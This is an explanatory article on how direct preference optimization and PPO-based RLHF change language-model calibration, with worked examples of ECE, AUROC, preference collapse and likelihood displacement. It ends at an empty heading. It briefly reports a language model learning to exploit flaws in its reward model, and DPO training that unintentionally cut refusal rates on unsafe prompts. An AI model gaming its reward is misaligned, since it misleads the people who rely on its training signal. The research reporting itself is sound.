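# Calibration after direct preference optimization and after PPO-based RLHF

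## What are DPO and PPO-based RLHF, and how is a model's confidence measured?

A language model writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next word, and these probabilities can be used to measure its confidence in an answer. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. It is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy. People who use a calibrated model can send its low-confidence answers to a human expert. An overconfident model gives few answers low confidence, so the expert doesn't see many of its errors.

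Developers usually finish a chat model by training it on human judgements about which of two responses is better, which tends to worsen its calibration. Two of the best-known methods for this preference training are PPO-based RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, using the proximal policy optimization algorithm) and DPO (direct preference optimization).

### From raw text to a chat model

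In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The penalty that training minimises is smallest when the predicted probabilities match real frequencies. If a phrase continues with "river" seven times out of ten, the best prediction gives "river" a probability of 0.7. Pretraining by itself therefore produces some calibration. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic and found that the largest gave well-calibrated probabilities on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The prompt had to show the options with letters, and calibration got worse when "none of the above" replaced one option.

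Pretraining teaches a model to continue text rather than answer requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes much of that gap by training the model to reproduce example responses. Preference training usually starts from the resulting model and uses a frozen copy of it, called the reference model, to keep the new model from changing too much.

Preference training needs comparisons between responses. In the simplest form, an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Each record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not whether either response is true or how confident its writer should have been. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) points out that reinforcement learning therefore encourages a model to put its probability on the most preferred answers, whereas pretraining encourages it to match how often each answer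 occurs.

### Two routes from the same comparisons

In PPO-based RLHF, developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training pushes the number for the chosen response above the number for the rejected one. The language model then writes its own responses to prompts. The reward model scores each response, and a penalty lowers the score as the language model drifts from the reference model. PPO makes the tokens of a response more probable if it scored better than another network, the value network, predicted, and less probable if it scored worse, with a limit on the size of each step. The updated model then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call this on-policy training because the training text always comes from the current model.

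DPO, introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. For each pair, the training program computes the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the model being trained and the reference model. It then updates the model to widen the margin in favour of the chosen response, relative to the margin in the reference model. This training is offline, meaning that the model generates no responses during training and learns from a fixed set of pairs, which people or other models may have written long before.

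PPO-based RLHF uses comparisons and then prompts, and produces a language model and a reward model that can score new text. DPO uses the comparisons and the reference model's probabilities, and produces only a language model. In theory, both methods optimize the same mathematical objective. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that in practice PPO is unstable, needs careful tuning and keeps several models in memory at once, and that a language model can learn to exploit the flaws of its reward model. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) lists much the same problems and also criticizes DPO for treating every comparison as a simple win or loss, however uncertain the judgement behind it.

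Several related offline methods followed DPO. Identity preference optimization (IPO) trains toward a fixed margin between the two responses instead of an ever wider one, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a good-or-bad label on single responses. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model.

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that Anthropic's early RLHF models looked miscalibrated, while the pretrained models had not. Tian and colleagues found a similar decline in Meta's Llama-2-70B. Those models were trained with reinforcement learning. DPO offered another way to use the same preference comparisons, which raised the question of whether the choice of method determines how much calibration a model loses.

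### Calibration as a number

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

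Suppose a model gives 80 of 100 answers at 95% confidence, and 68 of those are right (85%). It gives the other 20 at 60% confidence, and 11 of those are right (55%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so ECE = 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09. A perfect score is 0. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, an overconfident model and an underconfident one can have the same score.

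Researchers also compute ECE in different ways. Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin and count only the option the model ranks highest. Tian and colleagues square the gaps. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses bins of equal width and counts all four options of each question. Counting all four makes a large difference. If a model always puts 95% on its top option and is right 80% of the time, its ECE is 0.15 when only the top option counts. Each of the other three options gets under 2% on average but is right nearly 7% of the time, a gap of 0.05, so the ECE falls to 0.075 when all four count. ECEs from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and comparisons within one study deserve more trust.

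A second measure, AUROC, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. The 100 answers above include 79 right and 21 wrong, which makes 1,659 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 612 pairs and ties in 915, so the AUROC is about 0.64. This is only modestly better than chance because 12 of the 21 errors are in the 95% group.

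AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. A model that gives every right answer 99% and every wrong one 98% scores a perfect 1, even if a fifth of its answers are wrong and its ECE is close to 0.19. The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the 100 answers score 0.16.

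### How accuracy alone moves ECE

A model that attaches 95% confidence to every answer has an ECE of 0.15 if its accuracy is 80%. If more training raises its accuracy to 90% and it still attaches 95% to everything, its ECE falls to 0.05. The confidence still doesn't help tell which answers are wrong, so AUROC stays at 0.5. Tian and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which a system that guesses at random on two-way questions and always reports 50% has a perfect ECE.

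Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that a model's calibration score can improve simply because its accuracy does. If a model's confidence is a constant q and its accuracy is a, then ECE is |a − q|, so each point of accuracy an overconfident model gains lowers its ECE by one point. The Brier score also improves with accuracy when q is above one half. Real models' confidence varies, but the effect persists. Across 40 comparisons between pairs of models, differences in accuracy and differences in ECE correlated at −0.67, so the more accurate model usually looked better calibrated. Their main remedy is to compare two models only on questions that both get right or both get wrong, which typically keeps about 78% of the questions. On those questions, the model with the better raw score often lost its lead.

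This matters for preference training, which can change accuracy as well as confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models with their pretrained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. With the same prompting, the finished models were 3.7 percentage points more accurate on average, but their ECE was 0.13 higher. The gain in accuracy should have lowered ECE, so the confidence itself probably worsened by more than the 0.13 suggests. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the wider pattern to what developers choose to optimise, since they measure accuracy but mostly don't measure calibration.

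### Four ways to read confidence

ECE and AUROC need a confidence for each answer, and there is more than one place to get it.

For multiple-choice questions, researchers often measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities. The prompt lists options A to D and stops where the answer should begin, and the evaluator looks up the probability of each letter as the next token. If A has 0.60, the other three letters total 0.20, and tokens that aren't options make up the remaining 0.20, then rescaling over the four letters gives a confidence in A of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The rescaling matters for chat models, which tend to open with "Sure" or "Certainly" instead of a letter.

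Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers, because the probability of a single answer is split among different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington." Measured confidence also depends strongly on the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) fixed the answers of five open chat models on four datasets and changed only the text before them. The average token-probability confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 settings with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. Studies that compare two training methods can avoid this problem only by using the same prompt for both.

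Another approach is to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability the model assigns to "Yes" or "True". Kadavath and colleagues call this P(True). It works for any kind of answer, including a paragraph or a computer program, and it improves when the prompt also shows several other answers the model has produced. However, it is biased towards the model's own answers. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer from the user's message into the model's own turn, P(True) rose by 16 percentage points on average.

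Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model for a number. Its answer, such as "90%" or "8 out of 10", is called stated confidence, and people who use a chat model through its ordinary interface rarely see any other measure. Stated confidence can differ greatly from the token probabilities. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), it averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Some models also failed to produce a readable number.

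Finally, an evaluator can ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten samples say "Canberra", the confidence is 0.7. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) explains that a confident model should give stable answers. However, a model can also repeat the same mistake ten times. Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers per question because token probabilities were not available for several of the commercial models they tested. They had another language model judge which differently worded answers meant the same thing. Agreement estimates the model's output probabilities without access to them, so it tends to rise when training concentrates those probabilities on one answer.

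### Why training can move one reading and not another

Suppose training raises the probability of letter A from 0.60 to 0.99 on some question. The model chose A before and still does, so its accuracy doesn't change, but its token-probability confidence rises. Its stated confidence need not rise too. "8 out of 10" is itself a piece of text, and its probability after the words "how confident are you?" depends on what training did to sentences of that sort. A model can also learn to write "95%" everywhere while the probabilities on its answer letters stay the same.

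Post-training can change a model's token probabilities while changing its internal predictions only slightly. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with its post-trained chat version, layer by layer, on MMLU. Where the two versions agreed on the answer, their internal predictions stayed close through the network, but the chat version still ended with inflated confidence.

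Post-training changes ECE unevenly across models. The table gives ECE before and after all post-training for three of the models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, with the same plain prompt format both times.

| Model | Token probability | P(True) | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 → 0.12 | 0.19 → 0.28 | 0.35 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.16 → 0.23 | 0.45 → 0.59 |
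| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.46 → 0.71 |

Calibration got worse on every measure in every model, but it worsened most on stated confidence for Llama, token probability for Qwen and P(True) for Gemma. Measuring only token probabilities would have made the damage to Llama's calibration look mild.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found some evidence about the cause in the internal activity of three open models. They identified patterns that predict how often a model gets a question right and patterns that predict the confidence it states. The two kinds of pattern are almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 on a scale where identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. Strengthening the stated-confidence pattern in Llama-3.1-8B raised its average stated confidence on mathematics problems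 from 45% to 86%. The two are not completely separate, however, because when a model solved the problem and rated itself in a single reply, pushing up the rating also made its answers worse.

DPO and PPO may not affect these measures of confidence in the same proportions. Under PPO, the reward model scores every new sample, so if it favors confident wording, it can make the model's writing sound more confident whether or not the probabilities on the answer letters change. DPO trains on fixed preference pairs, so the model learns to favor confident wording only to the extent that those pairs do.

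## Would DPO and PPO distort confidence equally if both reached their common optimum?

In theory, DPO and PPO-based RLHF would distort confidence equally, because they share an objective. If both reached its optimum from the same comparisons, they would produce the same model, with the same calibration on every measure. At the settings developers commonly use, that model would assign near-certain probability to answers that people only mildly prefer. This would be overconfidence only if those answers were wrong too often, so the effect on calibration needs a separate argument.

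### The shared objective

The usual measure of how far a model has moved from its reference model is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability the model gives to response y, and π_ref(y) the probability the reference model gives it. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) × log[π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The divergence is 0 when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as π puts probability on responses that are unlikely under π_ref. If r(y) is the reward, the objective is to maximise

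(average r(y) over responses sampled from π) − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

so β sets the price of moving away from the reference model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, derive the optimum in a few lines. The objective is the average of r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives −β log[π(y) ÷ (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]. The quantities π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) don't generally sum to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

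π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

The objective now equals β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of 0 only when the two distributions match, so π* is the only model that maximizes the objective. It is the reference model with every response reweighted by exp(r(y)/β).

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

DPO uses the formula for π* in reverse, solving it for the reward:

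r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Z is a sum over every possible response, which makes it impractical to compute. It drops out under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of preferences in which the probability that people prefer A to B depends only on the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Both rewards contain the same β log Z, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains only the probabilities of two language models. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability this formula gives to the annotator's choice:

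loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

The reward model in PPO-based RLHF trains on the same loss as DPO, with its scores for the two responses in place of DPO's two β-scaled log-ratios. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the β scaling the margin in the DPO loss is the same β that multiplies the KL penalty in the original RLHF objective.

### How a 60% preference becomes 98%

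Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the optimum gives

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default, which makes the exponent 10. When the reference model gives two responses equal probability, preference odds of 1.5 become odds of about 58 (1.5 to the tenth power), or a split of about 98 to 2. Even a slight preference of 55% becomes a split of about 88 to 12. The table shows the probability of A relative to B when both are equally likely under the reference model.

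| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0.1, the KL penalty is too small to prevent this. Moving from 50/50 to 98/2 raises the average reward by about 0.20, while the KL divergence of about 0.61 adds a penalty of only 0.06. At β = 1, the penalty for the same move would be 0.61, and the optimum is 60/40 instead.

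Even β = 1 preserves people's shares only if the reference model gives the two responses equal probability. If the reference model splits 9 to 1 in favour of B, a 60% preference for A leaves A with only 14%. At other values of β, the reference model can cancel the effect of the exponent for one pair. At β = 0.5, for example, a reference model that splits 40/60 against A also ends at 60/40. But the shares match for every possible preference only when β = 1 and the reference probabilities are equal.

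In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this distortion preference collapse, in which the model favours one response far more strongly than the people whose preferences it learned from. They stress that it happens even with a perfect reward model, because the training objective itself causes the distortion. Raheja and Pochhi attribute preference collapse to the absence of a KL penalty. Removing the penalty does cause it, since the best model then always gives the response with the highest reward, even if only 51% of people prefer it. But Xiao and colleagues argue that the usual penalty doesn't cure the problem and adds the reference model's own bias.

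That bias can be large. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's split of probability between the two responses was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of about one half, ten extra tokens make a response about a thousand times less likely, so a split like that is weak evidence of which response is better.

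Xiao and colleagues write about RLHF and ran their experiments with PPO, but their argument concerns only the optimal policy, π*. DPO has the same optimum, so it would show exactly the same preference collapse. IPO would not, because it starts from a different objective, as *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with −log π(y), a bonus for variety. The optimum then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which matches the preference shares without a reference model. They prove that no other penalty does this, except variants whose extra terms don't affect the optimum. OPT-1.3B produced garbled text with the simple version, so they applied the bonus only to responses that were reasonably likely under the reference model and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

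With β = 1, this version reduced but did not eliminate the mismatch between Llama-2-7B's preferences and its reward model's, which fell from 2.23 to 1.57 in KL divergence. The average response also became more than twice as long, and the entropy of the output, a measure of its variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method rewards variety. For smaller values of β, Xiao and colleagues compared the model with a reward already divided by β, so the experiments test the removal of the reference model's bias but not the effect of the exponent 1/β. They left a DPO version of the remedy to future work.

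### When sharper preferences mean overconfidence

Preference collapse concerns how well a model matches people's preferences, which is separate from how well its confidence matches the truth. Xiao and colleagues call for matching preferences only on questions without a single correct answer. Rafailov and colleagues give an example of why preference matching would be a poor goal elsewhere. If half of all people believe a misconception, a model should know that the misconception is common, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. Developers want some sharpening on factual questions.

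But researchers also read those output probabilities as confidence. Suppose that on a set of two-option questions, the reference model gives its first choice 70% and is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Annotators can't check the facts and prefer the more familiar-sounding answer, which is always the model's first choice, by 60 to 40. At β = 0.1, the optimum raises the model's confidence in that choice to 99%. Its answers don't change, so its accuracy stays at 70%, and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.29.

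If the annotators instead prefer the right answer by 60 to 40 on every question, the optimal policy favors the right answer even where the reference model's first choice was wrong. Accuracy rises to 100% and average confidence to about 98%, so the model is slightly underconfident. The sharpening is equally strong in both cases, but it causes overconfidence only when it raises confidence more than accuracy.

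Real annotators fall between the two. Suppose the reference model is indifferent, 60% of people favour one answer to each question, and that majority is right on 80% of the questions. At β = 0.1 the model is 98% confident and 80% accurate, so it is overconfident. At β = 1 it reproduces the 60/40 split, so it is 60% confident and underconfident by 20 points. A β of about 0.29 would make it 80% confident and perfectly calibrated. A model that preserves preference shares can therefore be worse calibrated than one that doesn't.

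π* assigns probabilities to whole responses, and many responses can give the same answer. Suppose a reference model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives 35% each to "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", and 15% each to "Sydney" and "The capital is Sydney". People prefer full sentences by 60 to 40 and don't care which city is named. At β = 0.1, the optimum puts 98% on full sentences, and the most likely response rises from 35% to 69%, but the total for Canberra stays at 70%. An evaluator who reads confidence from the probability of one wording would see it nearly double, while one who samples many answers and groups them by meaning would see no change.

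The same reasoning applies to token-probability confidence on multiple-choice tests. The optimum sharpens the probabilities of the letters A to D only if their rewards differ on that kind of prompt. Comparisons of chat replies contain little direct evidence about whether "B" should get a higher reward than "C" on a physics question, so the effect depends on how training generalises. If all four letters get the same reward, their relative probabilities stay unchanged even when β is very small.

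### Where the equivalence breaks down

All of this applies equally to PPO and DPO at their common optimum. If a PPO model and a DPO model differ in calibration, at least one condition for reaching that optimum was not met.

The simplest condition for a common optimum is that both methods use the same reference model, preference data and β. Published studies don't always meet it. In their main experiment on a known reward, Rafailov and colleagues varied β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO but set a target KL divergence for PPO. This matters because small differences in β have large effects. If people prefer one of two responses 60% of the time and the reference model gives both equal probability, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the optimal policy's probability of choosing that response over the other from 98.3% to 99.97%.

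The two methods also need a reward that fits the preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that sometimes no model of any size can fit them. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model requires 69% to prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no reward fits all three figures, even though people rank the responses consistently. This failure alone doesn't make DPO and PPO differ, because DPO and PPO's reward model minimize the same loss and can make the same error.

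DPO and RLHF can perform differently when only one of the two networks, the reward model or the language model, can represent what it needs to. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the language model can't represent π*, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better, because it learns the right reward and then finds the best available language model for it. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage because it doesn't use one. If both models are limited in equivalent ways, the two methods perform equally well.

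Experiments with GPT-2-large agreed with the first two predictions. Shi and colleagues weakened the language model by freezing half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last layers. They used a version of DPO that trains on fresh samples, and measured reward, not calibration. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) also traces DPO's errors to the limits of the language model. Its analysis uses an approximation that becomes accurate when β is large and both methods stay near the reference model, so its conclusions are less certain at β = 0.1.

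With limited data, the two methods can reach different results even when both networks are large enough. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas DPO has to fit the probability of each token, which also depends on everything that could follow it. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to (k log d)/n, but DPO's shrinks only as d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, the difference is roughly fourteenfold, ignoring constants. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, the reward model's advantage appeared as the data became scarcer. A less accurate reward could make a model's confidence either too high or too low, so the result doesn't predict which method is better calibrated.

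Coverage is another condition, and it probably matters more for confidence. The derivation requires the reference model to give every response some probability, and the comparisons must also provide information about every response the trained model might give. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. As Wills and colleagues note, both probabilities can fall while the ratio shifts toward the preferred response.

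Suppose the reference model gives A and B 45% each and a third response, C, 10%, and the data compare only A and B, with 60% preferring A. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever A is about 58 times as likely as B. One such model gives A 88.5%, B 1.5% and C 10%. Another gives C 90% and A just under 10%. If C is wrong, the second model is confidently wrong, but it has the same DPO loss as the first.

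PPO is less exposed to this problem because it samples C, scores it and incurs the KL penalty for making it more likely. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) proves more generally that every solution of PPO's objective also minimises the DPO loss, but that some minimisers of the DPO loss do not solve PPO's objective. Raheja and Pochhi report the corresponding theorem that offline methods need data covering the responses of every possible model, while on-policy methods need to cover only those of the optimal one. PPO is still at risk, since a reward model trained without responses like C may score C far too highly.

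Finally, both methods have to finish optimising. PPO applies the KL penalty throughout training, but Raheja and Pochhi explain that in DPO the KL constraint holds only at the optimum. A PPO run and a DPO run that both stop early can therefore produce quite different policies.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose one more condition, that the reference model must not lean too far toward the rejected response. They argue that RLHF and DPO otherwise optimise different things, but their own equations imply that the two share an optimum. Suppose the reference model favours B by 100 to 1, the preference for A is 60%, and β = 0.1. With unlimited data that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the DPO loss is lowest when the odds of A have risen by a factor of 58, which is exactly what the RLHF optimum requires. Both methods would still favour B, 63 to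 37. The paper also argues that DPO's updates weaken as training proceeds, but that affects how quickly DPO reaches the optimum, not where the optimum is.

There is direct evidence that real training runs don't reach the common optimum. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. At the same KL divergence from the reference model, DPO earned more reward than PPO, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Both methods would have earned the same reward at the optimum, so at least PPO had fallen short. Shi and colleagues cite later studies in which RLHF with a good reward model beat DPO, so which method falls further short varies.

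## Does DPO cause overconfidence by pushing probability toward chosen responses?

Pushing probability toward chosen responses only partly explains DPO's overconfidence. DPO widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses, but researchers who tracked chosen responses during training often found them becoming less probable, contrary to one common explanation of the overconfidence. The model can still become more confident, because probability tends to move to whatever was already most likely. Its confidence also depends on the path training takes, since real training runs stop short of the optimum that DPO and PPO share.

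### The explanation and the gradient behind it

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) contrast DPO with SFT, which trains a model's probabilities to match how often each answer occurs in the data. DPO instead fits the probability that people prefer one response to another. It models this using only how much the chosen response's probability has risen relative to the rejected one's, compared with the reference model, so the absolute probability of either response doesn't matter. Xie and colleagues conclude that a model can predict preferences accurately only by moving toward overconfidence in the preferred outputs, which sharpens its probabilities much as PPO and GRPO do.

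The gradient of the DPO loss shows how much of this follows. Let M be the margin the chosen response has gained over the rejected one:

M = log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) gives the gradient in a compact form:

gradient of the loss = −β × σ(−βM) × [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)]

Each training step moves the model's parameters against this gradient, and β scales the step. The factor σ(−βM) is the probability that the current model, used as a reward model, assigns to the wrong ranking of the pair. It equals one half at the start, when the margin M is 0, and shrinks as M grows.

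At β = 0.1, the factor shrinks slowly. It falls from 0.5 to 0.1 only when M reaches about 22, a roughly 3.5-billion-fold increase in the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one. If annotators split 60 to 40 on a pair, the opposing labels balance once the odds have risen 58-fold, as at the common optimum. If every label for a pair favors the same response, there are no opposing labels to balance the push toward it.

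DPO gives the chosen and rejected responses equal and opposite weight, so Xie and colleagues are right that it doesn't fix their absolute probabilities. Both probabilities can therefore fall, as Wills and colleagues noted. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) maps the loss and shows that it is lowest where the rejected response has almost no probability, regardless of the chosen response's probability.

### Chosen responses often become less probable

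Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues drew attention to falls in the probability of chosen responses in *Smaug* (2024). According to *MaPPO* (2025), they and Tajwar and colleagues showed, by analysis and experiment, that the expected DPO gradient often lowers the log-probability of the chosen response. Pal and colleagues suspected that the falls came from pairs of responses that differ in only a few words. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. The developers of the Bielik language model adopted DPO-Positive, and their *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes its advantage over DPO as clearest on such pairs.

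Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue in *From r to Q* that we should expect the probability of chosen responses to fall. The average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over responses sampled from the reference model is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is 0 before training and negative once the model has changed. Developers often run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, which makes those responses resemble samples from the reference model, so their average log-probability should fall too. When the researchers ran SFT and then DPO on the open model Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts, chosen and rejected responses both lost probability during DPO, while the gap between them grew. Without SFT, the chosen responses stayed above their starting probability.

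The identity behind this argument holds for any model that has moved from its reference, including one trained with PPO. It is also compatible with growing confidence. Suppose the reference model splits 60/40 between two answers, and training moves the split to 90/10. The average log-ratio is 0.6 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.4 × log(0.1/0.4) = −0.31. The average log-probability of responses sampled from the reference model has fallen, although its favourite answer has gained 30 percentage points.

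A chosen response can lose probability even at the optimum that DPO and PPO share. Suppose A, B and C are equally likely under the reference model, 60% of people prefer A to B, and 60% prefer B to C. With Bradley-Terry preferences and β = 0.1, A ends with 98% of the probability and B falls from 33% to under 2%, even though B is the chosen response in most of its comparisons with C. A drop in a chosen response's probability is therefore not by itself evidence that DPO has gone wrong or that PPO would have done better.

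Other drops in the chosen response's probability are harder to justify. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called this likelihood displacement and reproduced it with very simple data. Using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, they ran one round of SFT on the preferred one-word answers, then trained with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

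| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", a variant of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
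| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

The variants differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, so a shift to them doesn't change the answer. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when probability moves to a response with a different meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it more likely to answer "Yes".

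They found the same problem in longer responses. Two chat models each wrote pairs of responses to unsafe prompts, and the researchers then trained them with DPO to prefer refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. On the training prompts, DPO cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Displacement can therefore occur even when a model trains on its own responses. It can also change which answer a model gives, and so affect its accuracy as well as its confidence.

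### Where the probability goes

If chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses must gain it. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace much of this shift to what they call the squeezing effect. A model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. When a gradient step lowers the log-probability of one token, it lowers that token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens get the largest boost.

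Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and one step of unit size pushes down the last.

| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.68 |
| Second | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.06 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The most likely token gains 0.08 in probability, though nobody preferred it. The rejected token had a probability of only 0.01, so about nine tenths of the gain comes from the second and third tokens, which nobody rejected. If the same step instead pushes down the most likely token, its probability falls to 0.44 and the other three all rise.

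Ren and Sutherland prove that, in a simple softmax classifier, training against one option always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely remaining option. This effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked and the rejected option is unlikely. Offline preference data often create these conditions, because the model being trained may assign little probability to responses it didn't write.

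To look for the effect in language models, they trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the probabilities of chosen responses, rejected responses, paraphrases of both and unrelated text, all of which eventually fell. They then fed the model each chosen response token by token and recorded the probability of the model's most likely next token at every position. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses by less, from −130 to −90.

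This is close to a direct measurement of rising token-probability confidence. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends this work, reports a similar rise when the preceding text was random, so the rise is not limited to the training responses. But the experiment didn't test whether the top guesses were right, and eight passes is a lot of training. In several models, the chosen responses gained probability at first and lost it only later.

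Ren and Sutherland also tested the cause by running SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, which made the rejected responses likely before DPO began. The log-probability of the model's top guesses then dropped when DPO started, instead of climbing at once, and the other responses lost probability more slowly. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT judged this model's answers better than the ordinary version's 69% of the time.

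### When the chosen response gains and when it loses

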